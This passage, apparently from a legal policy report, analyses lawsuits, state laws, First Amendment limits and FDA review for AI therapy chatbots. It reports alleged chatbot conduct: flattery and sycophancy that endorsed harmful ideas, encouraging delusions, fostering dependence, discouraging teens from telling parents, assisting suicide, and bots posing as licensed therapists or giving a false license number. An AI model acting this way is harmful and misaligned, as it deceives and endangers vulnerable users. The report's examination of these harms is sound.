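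Insurance pays most of these claims, and a typical policy covers $1 million per claim. This protects clients, who might otherwise win a judgment against a therapist who can't pay it, but it also means therapists rarely pay damages themselves. Insurers must report malpractice payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that boards and hospitals can search but the public can't. A payment can therefore affect a therapist's career long after the case ends.

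### States sue OpenAI

Companies have no license to lose, so states have relied on lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped bring.

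The eight states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. They give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry".

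Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The state wants civil penalties and court orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Texas followed on October 23, asking for $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors in the state, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. That is a reason to be skeptical of the state's accusations, though a court will decide them on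 the evidence.

More suits may follow. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a group of 42 states, asking about its advertising, its handling of health data and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* explains how other states could adapt Kentucky's case to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

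Ten states have sued OpenAI, and none of them has one of the eight AI therapy laws compared earlier. They are suing under older laws against deception and dangerous products, which apply to a general-purpose assistant even if its maker never called it therapy.

No state appears to have announced a penalty under any of the eight AI therapy laws by early December 2026. Five of them took effect only between June and August, but those in Illinois, Nevada and Utah have been in force for more than a year. Companies may have complied by withdrawing or relabeling their products, as Ash and Earkick did, or the agencies may be making little effort to find violations.

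Illinois allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but nobody knows how large a total penalty would be until a state imposes one. A company could treat the fine as a minor business expense if offering an app counts as one violation, but could owe up to $1 billion for a single week if each conversation counts and its app has 100,000 conversations that week. Legislators who want the penalty to deter companies should specify what counts as a violation.

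### What injured users and families claim

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a dangerous product. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the company should have built the product differently, for example by having the chatbot end a conversation about methods of suicide. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew of a danger and did not tell users. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

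Malpractice depends on a professional's duty to a client and a profession's standard of care, and a chatbot has no profession. Product liability claims avoid this difficulty, but product liability developed for things like cars and drugs, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company had programmed the chatbots to pose as real people, including "a licensed psychotherapist" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product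 Liability Claims* concludes that the case left open whether the chatbot was a product.

The largest group of cases against OpenAI is in San Francisco. It includes *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame for Adam's death. The family's lawyer called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and said the company had argued that Adam broke its terms of use, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

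In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with eleven similar cases so that one court could handle their common questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The article described all twelve as wrongful death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that only five of the eight cases in the request for coordination involved a death. Those who died were between 16 and 48 years old. Other plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or worsened their mental health, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more suits on October 14 and expects them to be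 added to the coordinated cases.

A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a related state court case should end this one, so the ruling is not evidence that the family will win.

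In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapist could dispute what a patient had revealed, but under *Tarasoff* and similar laws usually could not claim that no such duty exists.

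### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a member of a support forum posts dangerous advice about medication, an injured reader can sue that member but usually not the forum. Without this protection, a forum might have to check every post or close.

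For chatbots, the dispute is over who provided the words. Plaintiffs argue that the company is the speaker because its model writes the answers to users' questions. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that AI generates. A company can respond that its model learned from other people's writing and that users direct its output. That argument is strongest for a service like Character.AI, where a user may have written the description that made a character dangerous.

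Courts have decided less about Section 230 defenses for chatbots than TNW (2026) suggested when it reported that courts had rejected them. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that the early cases mostly concerned other questions, because the plaintiffs challenged how the companies had designed their systems. The firm expects such claims to fare better than ones that treat the company as a publisher.

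A federal court in California ruled on Meta's advertising tools in March 2026. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think platforms may lose Section 230's protection for advertisements their own AI produces if other courts follow that decision. The same reasoning would fit a chatbot's replies well, since a reply usually differs more from what the user wrote than an advertisement does from the advertiser's instructions.

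How much Section 230 protects a company also depends on when courts apply it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes the decision because services may now have to fight long, expensive cases that the statute should have ended early. The ruling could badly hurt a small forum for people with depression, but it also gives families suing a large AI company a better chance of seeing the company's internal documents.

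Plaintiffs can lose even when Section 230 doesn't protect the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. A warning should help a company less against a claim of defective design, because telling users that a chatbot makes mistakes may keep them from believing a false statement but doesn't make the chatbot safer for someone who is suicidal.

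### Does losing a license deter more than a fine?

Supporters of requiring a licensed human can argue that a therapist has more at stake than a company. A therapist who spent eight years qualifying can lose the right to practice over one client, and insurance cannot restore the license. A company can pay a fine from its revenue, and managers who ignored warnings may keep their jobs.

Revocation also works on a therapist with no savings at all, whereas the proposed order against Cerebral would suspend most of the company's penalty.

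But deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as its size, and boards rarely punish anyone. A therapist who knows that the state sanctions a handful of people each year, often after a long delay, might not worry much. Training, conscience and colleagues may do more than the board to keep therapists careful. Complaints are a poor measure of whether therapists behave worse in states with inactive boards, because an active board may attract more of them.

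Florida and Texas both named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant alongside the company. If courts allow such claims against executives, they will have a reason to care about safety that a corporate fine doesn't give them.

The best argument for company penalties is that a company can change every conversation at once. Revoking a therapist's license protects only that therapist's clients, perhaps a few dozen people at a time. A court order or settlement can change how a chatbot responds to millions of users on the same day. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 required stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. Lawsuits can have this effect even before a judgment, as when OpenAI announced its parental controls after the Raines sued.

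Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that an ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, and her lawyer said the decision took less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so that part of the order only kept the company from restoring it. Most cases take far longer, and the Raines' suit is more than a year old.

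An update that changes every conversation at once can also spread a mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed users' harmful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, faster than a licensing board could have acted, but by then it had done more damage than any therapist could in that time.

So company-wide orders are better for fixing a known fault, and they would work without a licensed person. The case for a licensed person is stronger before release, when outsiders can't yet see the fault and someone inside the company has to be willing to delay a profitable product. Pharmacies have a similar role. California requires each one to name a pharmacist-in-charge, who is responsible for its compliance with pharmacy law and whose own license is at risk.

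A chatbot company could name a clinician in the same way. With 100,000 conversations a week, that person couldn't sensibly be held responsible for each reply, but could be held responsible for whether the company tested the software, measured what its flags missed and acted on what the reviewers found. The clinician would need the power to stop a release and legal protection from being fired for using it, because without them the company would just have hired someone to take the blame.

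## Constitutional and federal limits on state rules

Therapy is mostly conversation, so a state restricts speech when it requires a license to practice therapy. The First Amendment limits such restrictions. Federal courts have upheld license requirements for counselors and doctors who work remotely, but they are much less certain to uphold a requirement that no software can meet.

The outcome of a First Amendment case often depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate goal, so states nearly always win.

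Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its topic or message. They are even more suspicious of viewpoint-based laws, which allow one opinion on a topic and forbid the opposite one. They apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, such as limits on loudspeaker volume. In three recent cases, federal courts had to decide which of these categories laws on counseling and medical advice belong to.

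### A Virginia counselor with clients in New York

Elizabeth Brokamp has held a Virginia counseling license since 2004 and moved her practice online in 2020. During the pandemic, New York temporarily let out-of-state counselors treat people there, and Brokamp saw a client who had moved to New York. She turned away a former client in New York because the state board told her she would have to stop when the waiver ended. Unlicensed practice in New York is a felony that carries up to four years in prison. Brokamp sued, arguing that talk therapy is speech and that she needed no further permission to provide it.

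Brokamp lost in *Brokamp v. James* (2023), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The court presumed that her counseling consisted only of speech, but it called the license requirement content-neutral. New York defines counseling by its purpose (such as assessment or treatment), its focus (a disorder or problem in areas such as behavior or emotion) and its setting (such as a private practice). The counselor therefore needs a license whatever she and the client discuss, even if they talk about hobbies or favorite movies.

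The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that New York had an important interest in protecting people from incompetent or dishonest counselors, and it found that the burden on Brokamp was small. She had never applied for a license by endorsement, which she could get mainly by proving her Virginia license and experience, taking a course on child abuse and paying $371.

New York also lets individuals, churches, schools and other organizations give advice and support without a license. Brokamp argued that this exemption allowed life coaches to cause the harm the law was supposed to prevent. The court answered that a life coach who treats a mental disorder in private practice needs a license too.

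Another court classified a similar law differently. Brokamp had also sued the District of Columbia over its counseling license requirement, and in 2022 a federal trial judge there refused to dismiss her First Amendment claim. The judge considered the law content-based because it applied only if she spoke about certain topics, such as her clients' emotional or behavioral issues.

The Second Circuit has since used its reasoning outside mental health. Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching* reports that the court let New York restrict a nonprofit that coaches people in debt, and that the challengers planned to take the case to the Supreme Court.

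### Colorado's limit on what counselors may say

In the US Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who used only talk therapy, challenged a 2019 Colorado law as it applied to conversations with clients. The law forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. It expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to help someone through a gender transition. A counselor who broke the law could face a fine, probation or the loss of their license.

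The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and applied rational-basis review. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8 to 1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech doesn't become conduct because a state calls it a treatment. Colorado allowed counselors to express one view about a client's identity and forbade the opposite view, so the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. The Court sent the case back without striking the law down, but according to SCOTUSblog, it strongly hinted that the law would fail.

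Colorado argued that its law belonged to a long tradition of licensing medicine. Gorsuch rejected this because the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, and because licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession without dictating its members' opinions. Colorado also conceded that life coaches and others without a license could lawfully give the advice that it forbade Chiles to give.

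Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that are content-based but viewpoint-neutral. Kagan thought such a law would raise "a different and more difficult question", which neither justice decided. She reasoned that medical regulation often has to refer to what a doctor or counselor says, and that strict scrutiny might be unnecessary where there is no realistic danger that the state is suppressing ideas.

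Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In her view, Colorado was regulating a treatment that medical experts consider harmful and that happened to consist of talking. States have long used licensing and malpractice law to hold doctors to a standard of care, including in the advice they give. She thought the relevant tradition was state regulation of medical care, so the short history of counselor licensing did not matter. She feared that the ruling could make talk therapy "effectively unregulatable".

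That fear seems too strong for the license requirement itself, since the majority distinguished rules about who may practice from rules about which views therapists may express. It is more serious for the standards that apply after licensing, because a board that disciplines a therapist for what they told a client may now have to show that its standard doesn't favor one viewpoint. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will weaken states' defenses in other cases about medical regulation. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reports that litigants were trying to use it that way by July.

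### New Jersey's license for doctors on video

The Third Circuit applied the new decision five months later, on August 31, in the challenge to New Jersey's telemedicine law. Shannon MacDonald, who treats rare childhood cancers in Boston, and Paul Gardner, a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh, wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without getting a license there. MacDonald first treated one of her patients at the age of 18 months. That patient is now a teenager in New Jersey and has a yearly scan to check whether the cancer has returned.

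New Jersey argued that it was regulating medical practice, which is mostly conduct. The court disagreed because these doctors wanted only to talk to patients in the state. It also held that the law was content-based because it forbids a particular message, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, without a license. The court distinguished New York's counseling law, which depends on the purpose of a conversation rather than its message.

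A content-based law would usually have to pass strict scrutiny, but the court made an exception for medical licensing because of its long history. In 1518 Henry VIII gave London's Royal College of Physicians the power to license doctors, who then mostly observed, talked and prescribed. New York and New Jersey passed licensing laws before the American Revolution. Authorities rarely enforced the early American laws, and most states repealed them in the early 19th century, but every state had a licensing law by 1898. The court took this history as good evidence that medical licensing and free speech can coexist.

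The court did not decide which lesser test applies, because New Jersey's law passed intermediate scrutiny. According to the plaintiffs, an ordinary application cost $550 and took three months on average, while applying through the physicians' compact cost $700 and took "weeks". The court called these burdens "slight" for doctors who already had to maintain licenses at home. It ruled on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had tested the figures at trial.

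Under these decisions, the client-location rule is fairly secure for human therapists. A state can probably require a counselor in Virginia to get its license before treating clients within its borders, as long as the process is reasonably quick and cheap for someone licensed elsewhere. If the process took three years or cost $20,000, the counselor would have a much stronger case against the requirement.

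### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Brokamp, Chiles and the two doctors were people challenging limits on their own speech. When a company sues over a chatbot, the state can first argue that the chatbot's output does not count as speech under the First Amendment. If a court agreed, the state would probably need only a reasonable basis for its law.

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech is a preliminary one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not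 prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway's wording leaves open whether chatbot output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, explains that Conway thought the company had not shown why words strung together by a language model are speech, and so declined to treat them as speech at that early stage of the case. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the ruling a "punt". A Georgia state court had suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025).

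The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in the Garcia case that a chatbot's words can reflect the expressive choices of both its developers and its users. It warned that if this output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. This is a good reason to give chatbot output some protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also defends protection, while urging AI companies to work hard to prevent more deaths like Setzer's.

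First Amendment protection for chatbots would also have drawbacks. In an analysis published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a supporter of that protection expects it to defeat most injury claims unless plaintiffs can meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Courts could avoid that result by separating defects in a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses, though this is hard when the alleged defect is that the chatbot agrees with everything a user writes.

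The user's right to receive information may be a better basis for a challenge than any right of the software. A law against selling a book restricts what people can read, even though the book itself has no rights. Someone in Illinois who wants to discuss panic attacks with a chatbot could make a similar argument. The argument could still fail, since patients in the New Jersey case also raised First Amendment claims and lost along with their doctors.

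### A license that software can't get

A company that has withdrawn its therapy app from Illinois can probably challenge the state's law in court without risking a fine first. The Second Circuit let Brokamp challenge New York's licensing requirement without applying for a license, because the threat of prosecution had already made her stop counseling people there. Before the Supreme Court ruled in the conversion therapy case, AEI suggested that the case could guide a challenge to the Illinois act. The decision helps the company less than AEI suggested, because Illinois bars chatbots from providing therapy whether they urge clients to accept themselves or to change.

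The company would instead argue that the act is content-based. Illinois defines therapy by its purpose, to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, and New York's definition is similar. An Illinois judge who found the Second Circuit persuasive would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. A judge who preferred the Third Circuit's approach might focus on the word "diagnose", since a diagnosis is a message.

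The likely answer also depends on the state's federal circuit. Vermont is in the Second Circuit, so federal trial judges there must follow its ruling on New York's law. Nevada is in the Ninth Circuit, which called California's licensing of psychologists content-neutral in 2000. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, and Rhode Island and Maine are in the First. All these courts must now take account of the Supreme Court's 2026 decision, so the older rulings may be less secure than they look.

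If the Illinois act is content-based, the state will want to rely on the tradition that the Third Circuit used to uphold New Jersey's law. But that tradition concerns medicine, while counselor licensing apparently began in 1976, and New York didn't license counselors until 2002. The Third Circuit expressly declined to decide what other speech the tradition covers, because nobody disputed that it covered cancer doctors' advice.

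The state can answer that medical licensing has long covered people who treat others by talking. The Third Circuit cited a 1907 New York decision upholding the conviction of a man who gave no drugs but claimed to diagnose a disease and prescribed changes in diet and conduct. That precedent fits a chatbot that diagnoses depression or recommends a change in medication much better than one that talks someone through a breakup. A court that looked at actual conversations might find that the tradition covers only some of an app's replies.

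The burden is harder for Illinois to defend. Courts upheld the license requirements in New York and New Jersey partly because the plaintiffs could easily have met them, but Illinois has no license that a software company can apply for on behalf of its chatbot.

However, the company can't win just by showing that it is unable to get a license. Ordinary licensing laws completely exclude people who can't pass the exam, and courts don't invalidate those laws for that reason. But those people could take a test of competence, and Illinois offers no such test for software. The company can argue that the state assumed its product is unsafe without giving it a human applicant's chance to prove otherwise.

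Illinois can reply that the company is free to employ a licensed therapist, which might be a fair answer for a small service. But the act requires the professional to conduct the therapy, so the company would have to replace its chatbot with people. For a service with 100,000 conversations a week, that could cost over $80 million a year, compared with $550 for one of the New Jersey applications.

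A better reply is that a license does more than certify knowledge. It identifies a person whom the state can investigate, discipline and remove, and passing an exam would not make a chatbot such a person. The company also remains free to publish self-help material and general information about depression. The Third Circuit made a similar point when it defended medical licensing, noting that unlicensed people can still take part in public debate about medicine even if they can't diagnose individual patients. But general information is of limited use to someone who wants an answer about their own panic attacks.

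Intermediate scrutiny also requires the state to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural," in the Second Circuit's words, and that its law will reduce them directly. Illinois could cite the 2025 tests in which none of 29 mental health chatbots responded adequately to signs of suicide risk. That evidence would help more against an untested app than against one with good trial results. Gaps in the act wouldn't necessarily defeat it, because courts let a legislature deal with one part of a problem at a time. Illinois could restrict therapy apps, for example, even if people had similar conversations with general assistants.

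Rhode Island's version should be easier to defend because its exemption for federally cleared tools gives a company at least one way to prove itself. Anyone challenging the Illinois act could also cite the exemption as an example of how a law can protect the public while restricting less speech, although intermediate scrutiny would not require Illinois to adopt the least restrictive rule.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the Illinois act would probably fail. Preventing suicide is surely a compelling interest, but a ban that covers both mild stress and severe depression, with no exception for proven tools, is hard to call narrowly tailored. Under intermediate scrutiny, the case would be close and would depend heavily on the evidence about the particular product.

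A company could also claim that the Illinois act is too vague to follow. Brokamp made this argument about the overlap between "counseling" and "support", and lost because her website offered relief from trauma and anxiety through recognized methods of therapy. An app sold as "AI therapy for depression" would have the same problem. Earkick, which now calls its product a "chatbot for self care", could more plausibly say that it doesn't know whether the act applies to it.

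### Why states can ban false claims more easily

Bans on false claims avoid most of these difficulties. The US Supreme Court listed fraud among the few kinds of speech that states have long been able to restrict because of their content. A company that sells its chatbot as a licensed psychologist is deceiving customers about what they are buying, so the state doesn't need to prove that therapy licensing has a long tradition. It also doesn't matter much whether a court considers the chatbot's output speech, because the state can rely on the fraud exception if it is, and the company has no First Amendment defense if it isn't.

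The burden on speech is also small. Under Tennessee's law, for example, a company has to change only its advertisements, and users can have the same conversations as before.

But the exception covers only fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to extend the long-standing rules on fraud and defamation to every false statement. A novelist can invent a psychiatrist, and a user who writes a scene with a psychiatrist has not been deceived when the character claims a medical degree.

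This matters most for rules about what chatbots say in conversation. Pennsylvania has a good case on the exchange in which its investigator asked "Emilie" directly about a Pennsylvania license and got a false number. The case would be weaker if the investigator had told the chatbot to play a doctor. Colorado's law covers a system's outputs as well as its advertising, so Colorado officials will need to separate deception from fiction more often than Tennessee officials will.

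Laws that require factual disclosures are also relatively safe. The Supreme Court has applied less demanding review when a state makes a business disclose factual, uncontroversial information in its commercial speech. A notice that the user is talking to AI should qualify. Colorado also requires exempt wellness tools to state that they are no substitute for clinical care. A company might have a more serious objection to that statement if it had a trial showing that its app worked as well as a therapist for mild anxiety.

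Rules requiring crisis referrals would probably survive a legal challenge too, though states can't make businesses deliver whatever message the state chooses. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against California over its requirement that pregnancy centers give patients notices about state-funded services, including abortion. A crisis line's phone number is far less controversial, and displaying it leaves a chatbot free to say almost anything else.

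Some of the new protections for children may be harder to defend. New York's October law bans companion chatbots from encouraging users under 18 to keep secrets. A chatbot may tell a child to confide in a parent but may not advise against it, which looks like the one-sided Colorado rule that the Supreme Court condemned. New York can argue that it is regulating how a product manipulates children, not an opinion about secrets. That may persuade a court, but the aim of protecting minors isn't enough by itself. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors.

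### The Commerce Clause and a national product

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also read it as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

The doctors in New Jersey lost this claim too. The Third Circuit held that the law treated everyone alike, because any doctor with a patient in the state needs a New Jersey license. A specialist based in New Jersey with patients in six states faces the same licensing burden as one based in Boston, so the burden comes from having a national practice, not from being based elsewhere. For essentially the same reason, the court rejected a claim that the law discriminated against residents of other states. It also found that spending a few weeks and several hundred dollars to get a license was not clearly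 excessive compared with the benefit of checking doctors' qualifications. Courts give states extra deference here because states have traditionally regulated medicine.

An Illinois ban on AI therapy would pass the discrimination test if it applied equally to in-state and out-of-state companies. A company would do better to argue that it can't reliably tell which users are in Illinois and would have to withdraw its app from neighboring states, or the whole country, to be safe. The Third Circuit noted that the doctors had made no comparable argument about effects on the national market, and it cited older cases in which courts were concerned about a state law's reach beyond the state's borders.

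Illinois could answer that Ash's maker blocked users in the state without shutting the service down nationwide. Companies would lose some customers in Indiana and Missouri by mistakenly blocking people near the state line, but a court might accept that as an ordinary burden of selling online. The companies' argument would become much stronger if Illinois fined one of them for a few users who got around a careful block, because a company could then fully protect itself only by leaving the national market.

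### What Congress might override

Congress can pass a statute that preempts a state law, even one that satisfies the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause. Preemption means that the federal rule replaces the state law or prevents states from regulating at all. A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, but the federal government can challenge the statute in court.

Several proposals in 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections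 for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's support. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

The draft would probably not have affected most therapy chatbot laws, because its limit covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Illinois restricts who may offer therapy, and Tennessee restricts advertising, so neither law is aimed at how a company builds a model. Nevada's ban on systems "specifically programmed" to provide professional care comes closer to regulating development, but the state could say that it restricts offering the finished product, not developing the underlying model.

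A Senate proposal may go further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill's effect on therapy would depend on how the final text defined state AI laws and what exceptions it made.

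A broad definition could preempt Utah's disclosure rules for mental health chatbots along with the bans in other states. It might not affect Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which applies to anyone who practices medicine without a license and was not written for AI. Illinois could make the same argument, because its act forbids unlicensed therapy whether or not the provider uses AI. States that want their rules to survive preemption therefore have a reason to put them in general licensing and consumer protection laws, as Maine partly did.

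These were two of dozens of AI bills in Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. Until Congress passes one, a company that offers therapy chatbots nationwide has to deal with each state's law separately.

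## Approving the software instead of licensing a person

Illinois has no license that a chatbot can earn, but the federal government already reviews some of the software that treats illness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include apps as well as pacemakers. Under product approval, the agency examines a tested piece of software and decides whether the company may sell it for a stated purpose. A therapy chatbot could in principle go through this once for the whole country, but none had by September 29, 2026. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices then held 1,614 authorizations and no generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*

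### When an app counts as a medical device

An app is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a psychiatric one. The FDA judges intent mostly from what the company tells customers. A chatbot sold as a treatment for major depression is therefore a device, while the same chatbot sold for everyday stress may not be.

Devices that need review reach the market in three main ways. Under 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of product with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. Moen counts four psychiatric apps that the FDA has cleared since 2024, all through 510(k) and none with generative AI. Motivista, cleared in July 2026, treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as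 loss of motivation, in patients who also see a clinician.

Many mental health apps never apply to the FDA, because it does not review low-risk wellness products. Its wellness policy, which was revised in January 2026 and does not mention AI, covers products that make claims about managing stress or staying mentally sharp, but not products that claim to help treat an anxiety disorder.

Ash, the app that its maker blocked in Illinois, shows how differently one product can be described. Newsday called it an AI therapy app in September 2025. Two months later, Thomas Hull, a psychologist who works on Ash, told an FDA hearing that it supports people with stress and relationship problems, and asked the agency's advisers to affirm that such products could stay under the wellness rules. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records the opposite view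 from Diana Zuckerman, the president of a health research center, who argued that the two categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Zuckerman's objection is hard to answer, because a company labels its product before it knows anything about the user. The FDA could instead look at how people use the product, but that would include general-purpose assistants, which millions of people use for support even though nobody sells them as treatment.

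### A chatbot on prescription

The hearing was part of a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on November 6, 2025. The committee's outside experts give advice that the agency doesn't have to follow. They considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The example patient had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try software, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

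Committee members liked the prospect of reaching people earlier, especially in rural areas, but set demanding conditions. A doctor should first look for other causes, such as substance use or a metabolic problem, and agree with the patient on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. Trials should compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, count the danger signs it missed, and measure how well patients function in daily life. Members wanted clinicians to oversee the chatbot at the start of testing and then reduce that oversight in steps. Once the product was on sale, the company would have to watch for overuse and for changes in how the chatbot performed.

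The FDA then asked about versions with less supervision. Committee members would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. They thought AI could not yet reliably make the diagnosis, which requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicide risk. That judgment is a year old and newer models may do better, but a company would have to show that they do. For patients under 22, the committee wanted large trials involving child specialists and was very uncomfortable with any unsupervised use.

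Even in the safest version, a doctor has made the diagnosis and agreed on what happens if the chatbot isn't enough, though the doctor never joins the conversation. A state that accepted only products like this would therefore still require a licensed person's involvement, mostly before the therapy starts.

### What the FDA has done since

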